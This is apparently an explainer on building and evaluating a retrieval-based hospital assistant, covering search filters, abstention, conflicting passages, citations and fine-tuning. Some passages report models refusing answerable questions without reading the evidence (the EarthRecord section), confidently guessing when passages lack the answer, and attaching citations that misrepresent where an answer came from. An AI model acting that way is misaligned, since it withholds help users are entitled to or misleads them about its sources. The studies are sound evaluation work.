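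The filters should run before the software picks the top three passages. If they run afterwards, they leave only one of the three. The permission filter also has to run before anything reaches the model, since telling a model to keep a passage secret is much weaker protection than not supplying it. To test permissions, the hospital can ask the same questions from a porter's, a nurse's and a committee member's account and compare the lists of retrieved passages. If a filter is too strict, the assistant will be able to answer a question for a pharmacist but not for a nurse.

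Some systems reduce the scores of older passages instead of removing them. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues discount BM25 scores along a bell curve as documents age. If the curve had a standard deviation of one year, last year's page, now 14 months old, would fall to 4.6, about half its BM25 score. The current page, a month old, would stay at 7.6 and rank above it. But a gifts policy unchanged since 2019 and still in force would score almost zero. Ahmed and colleagues tried a reranker that combined relevance, date and signs that a document had been replaced. Even with accurate dates, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points. A reliable end date and a strict filter are better where the hospital can maintain them.

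### Tuning the steps together

The best choice at one step depends on the choices at other steps, so several research groups have automated the search for a good combination. Kartal and colleagues defined 46,080 possible designs and tried about 100 of them in each of six fields, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters the best designs so far. The winning designs scored 3.8% higher than plain embedding search on average, and 1.9% higher in medicine. All six winning designs used embedding search and a reranker, and none summarised the passages before giving them to the model. The test collections were small sets of Wikipedia articles with 100 questions each, and picking the best of 100 designs on 100 questions produces some improvement by luck. A hospital with clean, consistently worded documents may gain little from elaborate tuning.

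Strand and colleagues had a language model examine each design's failures and propose the next design. On 250 healthcare documents, mostly research articles, this approach reached a median accuracy of 77% after 30 designs, compared with 71.5% for the strongest conventional search method, and cost 58% as much per question. They chose exam questions that some designs answered and others didn't, so the gap would probably be smaller on everyday questions.

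They also tested skipping the trials and taking the highest-rated component for each step from public rankings. On all three of their public benchmarks, this did worse than the best of 30 randomly chosen designs, and on one it scored 54% against 71%. The hospital would do better to try a few dozen designs on its own questions, then confirm the winner on the part of the test set that it set aside.

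Questions that need several facts from different documents remain difficult. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, searched 609 news articles for passages to answer questions that each needed two to four facts. The top ten passages contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. They used embedding search alone, so a merged and reranked search might have done better. Still, a nurse who asks about a gift and a dose in one message relies on a single search to find two unrelated documents.

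### Putting whole documents in the prompt

The hospital can avoid the search by putting all its documents in the prompt. In 2024 Anthropic recommended this for collections of up to 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. IBM's 46-page conduct guidelines would fit easily. The gifts policy, which a search may miss, is also short enough to include in every prompt.

Banerjee and colleagues compared a long prompt with retrieval on questions about research papers, giving both the same 11 papers per question. The long prompt scored higher with all five models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is equivalent to only two to five of the 38 answerable questions. One reason for the difference was that questions identified a paper by its author or part of its title, which a passage from the middle of the paper doesn't contain. The retrieval versions also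 declined to answer 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% for the long prompt. In a second comparison, on the news articles, the long prompt led by 26 to 34 points, but it always contained the right articles, while the search had to find them.

The best models can now handle long prompts on simple tasks. In the same study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions that required combining two facts hidden in up to a million characters of unrelated statements. Real protocols resemble each other more than those statements did, so they are easier to confuse. According to *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026), studies comparing long prompts with retrieval have reached contradictory conclusions. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) offers a partial explanation, which is that long prompts do better when the evidence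 is spread evenly across documents, while retrieval does better when the evidence is in a few places and the search finds them.

Retrieval costs less than a long prompt, since a prompt of 200,000 tokens is 25 times as long as one with 20 passages of 400 tokens. Vendors charge less for text they have already processed for an earlier question, and Anthropic put the saving at up to 90%, which would reduce the cost ratio to about 2.5. The discount applies only while the text stays the same, so the hospital loses part of the saving whenever a document changes or users with different permissions need different prompts. Long prompts therefore suit a small, stable set of documents that everyone may see, though someone must still remove outdated pages, such as last year's dosing page.

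### Letting the model search

The hospital can also give the model a search tool and let it write its own queries. After reading the results, the model either searches again or answers. For the message about a gift and a dose, it could look up the gifts policy and then the dosing page.

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compares letting the model direct the search with using a fixed sequence of steps. Scores are out of 100 and are higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. The model was better at rewriting queries, averaging 55.6 against 52.8 for a fixed rewriting step. But the fixed system's reranker improved the order of results more, scoring 49.5 against 43.9 when the model could search again. The model did so only about 10% of the time, and then just over half of the documents were the same as before. Letting the model direct the search also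 used 3.3 times as many input tokens and took 1.5 times as long. Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by adding a reranker to the model's search tool.

A model that can try several queries may not need embeddings. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) reports that a model using only keyword and pattern searches performed about as well as a standard embedding system. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) had models answer 116 questions over long chat histories using either exact-text search or embedding search. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Exact-text search scored 2 to 23 points higher in all ten pairings of a model with the software that ran it.

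That result was not stable. In a second experiment, which also covered the complete histories, embedding search did better in five of nine pairings. Exact matching also suits chat histories because the answer is often a date or a name that someone typed.

The program around the model mattered about as much as the search method. With exact-text search, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in one program and 76.7% in another. GPT-5.4 fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when the program saved the search results to a file for the model to open instead of showing them directly. A hospital that changes that program should therefore rerun its tests, even if the model and documents stay the same.

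Model-directed search makes most sense for questions that need several lookups in a collection whose structure the model can follow. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* cites evidence that letting a model navigate works better than ordinary retrieval in well-organised collections on one subject, but not in broad collections of unrelated facts. Protocols filed by department and drug are closer to a well-organised, single-subject collection. For a single dose limit, which staff may look up hundreds of times a day, a fixed search is cheaper and faster. If the model runs its own searches, the search tool has to apply the version and permission filters to every query, because nobody can predict what the model will look for.

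## Making the model answer from the passages

After the search, the prompt contains the question, a few passages and an instruction to answer from them. The answer can still go wrong in four ways. The passages may lack the fact the nurse needs, and the model may fill the gap from its weights. A passage may contradict what the model learned in training. Two passages may contradict each other. And the model may cite a passage for a claim that the passage doesn't support.

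### How the errors add up

Three rates largely determine how often the assistant is right. Let r be the share of questions for which the search returns the needed passage, u the share of those that the model then answers correctly, and a the share of the remaining questions on which it abstains. Then

right = r × u

wrong = r × (1 − u) + (1 − r) × (1 − a)

withheld = (1 − r) × a

Suppose r is 90%, u is 95% and a is 70%. Out of 1,000 questions, the search finds the passage for 900, and the model answers 855 of these correctly and 45 wrongly. On the other 100, it abstains 70 times and guesses wrongly 30 times. So 85.5% of the questions get a right answer, 7.5% get a wrong one and 7% get none. When a nurse gets an answer, it is wrong 75 times in 930, or about 8% of the time. The table shows what happens if the hospital improves one rate and leaves the others alone.

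| Change | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 7.5% | 7% |
| Search finds the passage for 95% of questions | 90.25% | 6.25% | 3.5% |
| Model uses the passage correctly 98% of the time | 88.2% | 4.8% | 7% |
| Model abstains 90% of the time when the passage is missing | 85.5% | 5.5% | 9% |

Better search adds the most right answers, and better use of the passages removes the most errors. Better abstention adds no right answers, but in two of every hundred questions the assistant says it doesn't know instead of giving a wrong answer.

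The formula simplifies by counting every guess as wrong, though some are right, and by assuming that the model never abstains when it has the passage. The assumed search rate is realistic. In the Minecraft study by Thakur and colleagues, the search returned the target passage for 91% of the answerable questions. The abstention rate is much less predictable, ranging from 13% to 88% across models on questions that the wiki couldn't answer. With the other two rates as above, those extremes would put the share of wrong answers at 13.2% and 5.7%.

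### When the passages lack the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls passages sufficient if they contain enough information for a plausible, definite answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a test for sufficiency can't catch an outdated page. For example, last year's dosing page is sufficient if it gives a definite dose, such as "4 grams", even if the dose has since changed. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments of sufficiency matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples. Joren and colleagues then labelled several public tests this way. In one test, where each question requires several facts, over half of the questions came with insufficient passages.

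A model fills such gaps because it produces likely continuations, and a dose is the most likely answer to a question about a dose. Related passages can make this more likely by supplying suitable words and numbers. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and on 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that passages of any kind may make a model more confident. But all their questions had answers, so part of the fall occurred because retrieval supplied the information the models needed.

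Thakur and colleagues separated the two effects by looking only at unanswerable questions. They tested 27 models in 40 set-ups, running some models both with and without extended reasoning. Average correct abstention rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with one search. So passages usually help a model detect that a fact is missing, but the models still failed to abstain more than four times in ten. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly related to abstention.

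When the models were allowed up to two more rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. One model correctly abstained on a question about a "Sulfur Cube", which the corpus didn't cover, but after searching again it found a passage on Magma Cubes and answered from that. Combining query rewriting with reranking also lowered abstention for all 12 models that Thakur and colleagues tested. The hospital should therefore measure abstention again whenever it improves the search, since a higher r can come with a lower a.

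The passages often cover only part of a question. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote 30 cases, each with a three-part question and a short reference text that covered one, two or all three parts. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each case five times. When the prompt only introduced the text as reference material, Haiku made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama on 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say which parts the material didn't cover, and the rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama.

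This is the easiest remedy, and every retrieval system should include such an instruction. It has a drawback for weaker models, since Llama then withheld 7% of the answers that the text contained. Poor wording can make this worse. Thakur and colleagues found that a stricter prompt from another study, which allowed answers only from the passages, made models decline many answerable questions.

The errors that remained in Mohammadi's test were mostly overstatements. The text said that most programmes require a test score of 6.5, but a model answered that the score needed is 6.5. A hospital assistant making the same kind of error would turn "most adults can take 3 grams" into "adults can take 3 grams", which drops the warning about frail patients. Such errors are easy to miss. As a marker, Haiku found added claims in 2% of the covered parts for its own answers and 8% for Llama's, but the stronger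 Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% and 19%. A widely used automatic score for faithfulness did not help, because it counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

### Deciding when to answer

An institution can also put the decision to answer outside the model. The simplest rule is to withhold every answer whose passages are insufficient, but Joren and colleagues found that leading models were still right 35% to 62% of the time in such cases. Sometimes the model knew the answer from training, and sometimes it guessed well between two options. They therefore combined two signals: the sufficiency label s, which is 1 or 0, and the model's own estimate c of the chance that it is right. A small statistical model, fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, converts these into a risk:

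risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁c + w₂s))

The assistant answers only if the risk is below a threshold, which the hospital can set lower for doses than for visiting hours. Adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy among the answered questions by more than 10% in the best case, compared with using the model's confidence alone. That was for the open model Gemma on questions about Wikipedia, and there was no improvement on a harder test with the same model. The simpler rule may still suit the hospital for doses, because an answer from memory, even a right one, comes with no passage for the pharmacist to check.

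Training a model to abstain has been less successful. When Joren and colleagues trained a small model on examples whose answer was "I don't know", it abstained more but gave fewer correct answers. Thakur and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had trained for abstention. In one, correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The training made the models guess less and withhold more, but did not improve the trade-off between the two.

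Models without such training differ widely in how readily they guess. In Thakur and colleagues' tests with one search, Gemini 3 Flash abstained on 71.3% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-5 mini on 70.3%, but one Qwen3.5 model with extended reasoning abstained on only 15.6%. The Qwen3.5 models more often denied that the item in the question existed than said they didn't know. The prompt hadn't included a warning that the game might contain items newer than the models' knowledge, and Mohammadi's result suggests that a clear instruction could help.

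A model that notices missing information doesn't always abstain. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that left out necessary information. In its experiments, reinforcement learning made a model better at both noticing and abstaining, but a gap between the two remained.

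Some recent models have the opposite fault of declining questions that can be answered. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, includes questions that the images can't settle, and ten models abstained on these in at least 30 of 36 runs. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8% of runs on questions about recognising what the images showed, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of those questions every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of the 25 correctly every time. A hospital assistant with this fault would say, without having read the passages closely, that the protocols don't cover a question.

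### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

The hospital's new limit of 3 grams contradicts years of text in the model's training data that gave the limit as 4, and both sources affect the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites research that traced their effects to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Some heads mainly bring in text from the prompt, and others mainly recall facts from training.

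*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether models follow a passage or their own knowledge when the two conflict. The researchers collected 1,294 questions, 249 of them about drug doses, each with a passage that contained the answer. Six models answered every question without the passage, and again with versions of it in which the researchers had changed the answer, for example by multiplying a dose by a factor between 0.1 and 10. When GPT-4o had been right without the passage, it switched to the passage's wrong answer in 60.8% of cases. Claude Opus did so in 31.3%. The opposite error was much rarer, with the six models keeping their own wrong answer despite a correct passage in 4% to 7% of cases.

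The models were most likely to accept an error when it was believable. Asked for the maximum dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine, GPT-4o answered 20 milligrams without a passage, while the reference page gave 30. It accepted 45 from an altered page but went back to 20 when the page gave 300. A small typing error in a dosing page is therefore more dangerous than an absurd one. The models also followed passages less often when they were more confident in their own answers.

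Jeripity Venkata tested newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films and books, by placing one false sentence before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These rates don't show that newer models are more likely than GPT-4o to follow false text, because Wu and colleagues' 60.8% covers only questions that the model could answer unaided, whereas GPT-5.5 could answer only 62% of Jeripity Venkata's questions unaided.

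The instruction had a larger effect than anything else in the experiment. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. All five models followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 7.6% of the time, GPT-5.5 6.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11.8%, while two open-weight models still followed it 51% and 71% of the time.

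The hospital should choose the strict instruction, because the dosing page has to override the model's memory. But the assistant will then repeat any mistake in the page, and telling it to abstain when unsure probably won't help. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) replaced the right answer in genuine passages with a plausible wrong one. Instructions to abstain worked for small models when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. This fits Joren and colleagues' definition, since a page with a wrong dose is still sufficient for an answer.

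Wu and colleagues tried a correction that compares the model's answers with and without the passage and keeps the one whose confidence is higher relative to what is usual for that condition. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but errors from ignoring a correct passage rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The researchers had deliberately filled their test with wrong passages, and the correction would mostly do harm in a hospital where nearly every page is right.

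The hospital could instead make the comparison once, when someone adds or changes a page. Software would ask the model a few questions with and without the new page, and send any answers that differ to a pharmacist. The pharmacist could confirm the change from 4 grams to 3 in a few seconds, and would probably also catch a misplaced decimal point.

### When passages contradict each other

If last year's dosing page gets past the filter, the prompt will contain both the old and the current dose limits. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier studies in which models preferred the passage that agreed with their training. Here that would be last year's page, because text stating the old limit had years to accumulate in the training data.

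Adding more passages doesn't reliably settle a conflict. Wu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with four additional passages beside the altered one. On questions GPT-4o could answer unaided, it followed the wrong value 38.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a single passage. But when the main passage was right, the additional passages lowered Claude Opus's accuracy from 93.9% to 84.3%.

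*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conflicting stored notes about users. The models were better at noticing and explaining a conflict than at lowering their confidence or asking the user to clarify. User preferences are different from hospital protocols, but a model with the same weakness there would mention both limits and then confidently recommend one.

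Under Joren and colleagues' definition, contradictory passages are insufficient unless something in them shows which one applies. The software can supply that information by putting each document's recorded owner and dates into the prompt beside the passage. Ahmed and colleagues found that the date a document lapsed matters most. The system prompt can then state which source takes precedence, for example that the hospital's own protocol overrides a manufacturer's leaflet. If the rule doesn't settle the matter, the assistant should show both passages with their dates and name the department to ask. The hospital can test this by putting conflicting pages in the prompt.

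### Citations that don't support the answer

A reader can open a cited passage and check whether it supports the claim, but can't tell whether the model used it to write the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a model may write an answer from its weights and then attach a passage that happens to agree. The citation is then correct but misleading about where the answer came from. This matters for control because if the assistant gives the dose from memory and merely cites the dosing page, replacing the page may not change the answer.

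Wallat and colleagues looked for this in Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They collected its cited answers to questions from real users. They then took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor Penguin", added each one to the end of a different document, where it had no context, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

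The results suggest that the model often chose citations by matching words. The 57% figure doesn't measure how often its ordinary citations were false, because the researchers had planted the phrases to induce false citations. They also tested only a compressed version of one model, which is now old.

The problem is certain to occur in systems that write the answer first and then search for supporting documents, so the hospital should avoid that design. It can also require the model to quote the sentence it bases each claim on, and use software to confirm that the sentence appears in the cited passage. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that fail to support the claim. A second model can compare each claim with its quotation and remove the claims that fail.

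Neither check shows whether the model used the passage. To test this, hospital staff can change 3 grams to 2.5 grams in a test copy of the corpus and ask the question again. If the assistant still answers 3 grams and cites the altered page, it is answering from its weights.

### What deployed assistants achieve

Legal research tools show how these faults combine in commercial products. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal documents before answering. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The researchers tested the versions on sale in 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. They do show that retrieval from a professionally maintained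 collection did not by itself prevent hallucinations.

A small corpus makes the task easier. *Design and Evaluation of a RAG-Based Educational Assistant Grounded in Course Materials* (Borrás-Gené, 2026) describes an assistant for a Spanish vocational course in network administration. It answers from the teacher's materials and returns a fixed message when the evidence seems insufficient. In a test of 30 questions, marked by the author, it answered all 16 that the materials fully covered, 13 of them completely correctly and three partly. It withheld an answer to seven of the eight questions outside the materials. The eighth was about a feature of the software platform OpenShift, and the assistant answered it from passages on Kubernetes, a related system. This is the same mistake as answering a question about Sulfur Cubes from a page on Magma Cubes. With only eight such questions, the true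 abstention rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 98%.

GOV.UK Chat works on a much larger scale. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) launched it in the GOV.UK app in May 2026 to answer from 80,000 pages of official guidance, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). It uses the model behind Anthropic's Claude. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team scores whether answers keep to the retrieved content separately from whether they are accurate and complete.

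*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every requirement for published government content. Many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* adds that the assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope, helped by a new feature that asks users to clarify vague questions. If both figures applied to the same questions, about 79% would get an accurate answer, 9% an inaccurate or partial one and 12% none. That is somewhat worse than the error budget above, though the definition of a right answer is stricter here.

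An average over all topics can hide weaker ones. *New GOV.UK chatbot*, a test by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), found lower accuracy on tax questions, though from a much smaller sample. In one example, described in the magazine Tax Adviser, a user asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 would have to repay the winter fuel payment, a benefit for older people. The chatbot said no, but this depends on the person's total taxable income, which may include more than the pension. Its reply later referred the user to the right guidance, but someone who read only the first line would have missed the condition.

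This is the kind of overstatement that Mohammadi found, and the hospital's house style encourages it because replies are supposed to be short and give the answer in the first sentence. The style rule should also require the first sentence to include any condition that could change the answer. For the painkiller, the reply would begin with "3 grams in 24 hours for most adults, less with liver disease" and give the details below.

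## Fine-tuning on curated data

The simplest way to get the assistant to state conditions in the first sentence of each reply is to tell it to in the system prompt. If tests show that it still often leaves them out, the hospital can train the model on examples of the replies it wants.

To fine-tune a model on curated data, staff choose a behaviour, write or collect examples of it, check the examples, set some aside for testing, train the model on the rest, and compare it with the untuned model using its best prompt.

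### Choosing a behaviour that examples can teach

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the desired answers. Microsoft recommends it for style and tone, following instructions, and specialised tasks. Google Cloud is more cautious and recommends it for tasks whose output is fairly simple and easy to define, such as sorting messages into categories.

Format and tone are easy to teach through fine-tuning because every example demonstrates them. If a hospital writes 500 answers, all 500 can follow the house style, whatever the question. But the maximum dose of one painkiller may appear in only two or three of them, and learning it doesn't help the model with any other drug.

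Examples can also teach a model when to ask a question or refer someone elsewhere, but they have to include cases where it should do neither. For the gifts rule, some examples should have a present of unstated value, where the assistant asks what it was worth, and others an £80 hamper, where it doesn't need to ask. Otherwise the model may learn to ask every time. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that when tuned models can't answer a question, their replies imitate the ones that accompanied unfamiliar questions in training. If those training replies referred the nurse to the pharmacy, the assistant will probably do the same, and if they were confident answers, it will probably guess confidently.

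### Writing, checking and splitting the examples

The prompts can come from the same help-desk logs as the test questions, as long as no question appears in both sets. Each prompt should have the layout that the deployed assistant will receive, including the system prompt. Pharmacists can write the answers or, to save time, correct drafts from a stronger model. The drafts need thorough correction because a model trained on another model's answers can pick up its style and confidence without its accuracy, according to evidence cited in *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), a report by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells a training service.

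A few hundred examples may be enough to teach a model a style. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found that commercial models did best when given 50 to 150 facts to learn, the range that OpenAI's and Google's documentation recommended at the time. The hospital can train on 100 examples, then on 200, and stop writing more when doubling the number no longer improves the test scores.

A second expert then compares every answer with the current documents, looks for examples that contradict each other, and removes patients' details. Wu, Wu and Zou note earlier research on the risk that a fine-tuned model will repeat private information.

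Staff should also find out which facts in the answers are new to the model, because training on those can do harm. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for this. The researchers asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they checked the answer the model rated most likely and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers from any set was right. As a simpler test, a hospital could ask each question 20 times, then remove the unknown facts from the training data or move them into the prompt.

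The last step before training is to split the examples into training, development and test sets, keeping examples on the same subject together. If one wording of the painkiller question is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model may score well only because it memorised the answer. Most of the examples go into the training set. A smaller development set is used to decide when to stop training, and the test set stays unused until the end.

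### What the training minimises

Training software runs the model on a small batch of examples and measures its errors with a formula called the loss. It calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. In the formulas below, θ is still the original weights, and θ′ is the weights being trained, which start equal to θ and finish as θ + Δ.

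Continued pretraining uses plain documents. For a document made of the tokens w₁ to w_N, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁; θ′)

The sum runs over all N tokens, and log is the natural logarithm. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the loss is low when the model predicts the document well. Training this way on the hospital's protocols makes the model better at continuing protocols, but it doesn't show the model how to answer a nurse.

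Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to the answers only:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ′)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the pharmacist's answer. The probabilities depend on the prompt, but the loss excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model isn't trained to write nurses' questions.

Some qualities are easier to recognise than to write. For these, staff can compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its loss for one pair is

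L = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺ | x; θ′) / p(y⁺ | x; θ)) − log(p(y⁻ | x; θ′) / p(y⁻ | x; θ))])

In this formula, y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the worse one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. At the start both fractions are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes 1.39 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. A larger β makes the loss level off after a smaller change, which keeps the model closer to its original behaviour.

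The DPO loss depends only on how much more likely the model is to give the better answer than the worse one. The loss can therefore fall while the better answer becomes less likely, as long as the worse answer's probability falls faster. The hospital should read what the tuned model writes instead of relying on a falling loss.

### Learning from a prompted copy of the same model

If the model follows the house style well when the full style guide is in its prompt, staff don't have to write the training answers. They can train a copy of the model to answer without the guide as the original does with it. This method is called distillation from a prompted teacher, where the original is the teacher and the copy is the student.

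Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, have the student write an answer ŷ to each question x. At every position t in that answer, the software computes two probabilities for each possible next token v:

s(v) = p(v | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁; θ′)

q(v) = p(v | C, x, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁; θ)

C is the text that only the teacher receives, so s is the student's distribution and q is the teacher's. The loss adds up a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL, over the whole answer:

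L = average over x and ŷ of Σₜ Σᵥ s(v) log(s(v) / q(v))

For example, the first token of a reply might start either the answer itself or a polite preamble. If the teacher assigns these options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student assigns them 0.2 and 0.8, the reverse KL is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36. Once training has moved the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the reverse KL is about 0.04. It reaches zero when the two distributions match.

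Because the student's own probabilities weight the sum, the loss is largest for outputs that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) use the forward version, which swaps s and q and so penalises the student most for assigning low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher.

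Both versions give the model more information than a written answer does. In supervised fine-tuning, the target at each position is a single token, as if every alternative were wrong. Kujanpää and colleagues point out that this disturbs the model even where it already agreed with the teacher, and that averaging out the disturbance takes many examples. A full distribution shows which alternatives are also acceptable and leaves the student unchanged where the guide makes no difference.

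Training the student on its own answers also gives it practice recovering from mistakes. A model trained only on good answers gets no such practice, so one early mistake can lead to others. When the student writes the answers, the teacher's probabilities show what should follow each mistake.

To find the most useful questions for this training, Wu, Fang and colleagues rank them by how much higher the student's average log-probability per token is for its own answer than for the teacher's, and keep those with the largest gap. For the house style, this would drop questions the model already answers briefly without the guide.

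This method can only train the assistant to do what the teacher model already does. If the teacher model doesn't follow part of the guide even when the guide is in its prompt, pharmacists will have to write the training answers for that part.

### Training a small part of the weights

A model's weights are arranged in large matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it:

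W′ = W + BA

At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the number in W. Their product BA is the same size as W, 4,096 by 4,096, so every entry of W can change, but only in patterns that 16 columns and 16 rows can produce. BA is zero when training begins, so the tuned model starts out identical to the original.

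The pair of matrices is called an adapter. It is small enough to store separately, and the software can switch it off to recover the original model. This lets Kujanpää and colleagues use one copy of the model for distillation, as the student with the adapter on and as the teacher with it off.

According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA costs less and needs less training data, while full fine-tuning can reach higher quality. The difference in quality is clearest with large datasets. In Thinking Machines' experiments, a rank-32 LoRA adapter did 13% worse than full fine-tuning on a mathematics test after training on 400,000 prompts, mostly about reasoning. A few hundred examples of house style are unlikely to exceed an adapter's capacity.

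Staff should score the model on the development set after each epoch and keep the version that does best. They then run that version and the untuned model on the test set, each with the system prompt that suits it. The test should also include questions on subjects the training didn't cover, because the scores for house style won't show whether the model got worse on them.

### Facts that are new to the model

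The hospital could try to teach the assistant the new dose limit by training on it. Wu, Wu and Zou, who also ran the ClashEval study, tested this kind of update in 2024 on three OpenAI models and two Google models. The updates included real changes to medical guidance, such as a US decision that lowered the minimum age for the narcolepsy drug pitolisant from 18 to 6. They trained the models on question-and-answer pairs, then asked about the same facts in a different form, such as a short case about a 7-year-old patient.

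On average, the models correctly answered 19% of questions about updated medical guidance and programming code, and 37% of questions about new facts, such as recent news. The OpenAI models could repeat the new facts almost perfectly when asked in the original words, so they had mostly learned the wording. After training on the body weights of invented people, no model got better at saying which of two people was heavier. The Gemini models struggled even to memorise their training examples. All five models are now old and the researchers used the vendors' default settings, so current services may do better.

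Gekhman and colleagues found that such training can also damage what the model already knew. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model of the time, on factual questions, varying the share whose answers it didn't know, and then tested it on different questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell in nearly a straight line:

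accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

Both shares are fractions of the whole training set. The formula gives 44.2% if the model learns a set made up entirely of known facts, and 36.4% if half the facts are unknown and the model learns the whole set.

Stopping early avoided most of the damage. When every training fact was unknown, the model scored 37.5% at its best point on the development set and 25.8% after 50 epochs. Its score on questions it had reliably answered before fell from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same period. Removing the unknown facts also worked. The model scored higher after training on facts it got right only some of the time (43.6%) than on facts it always got right (40.5%).

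Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later studied the cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained small open models (Qwen and Llama, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights) on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts known before training fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed level.

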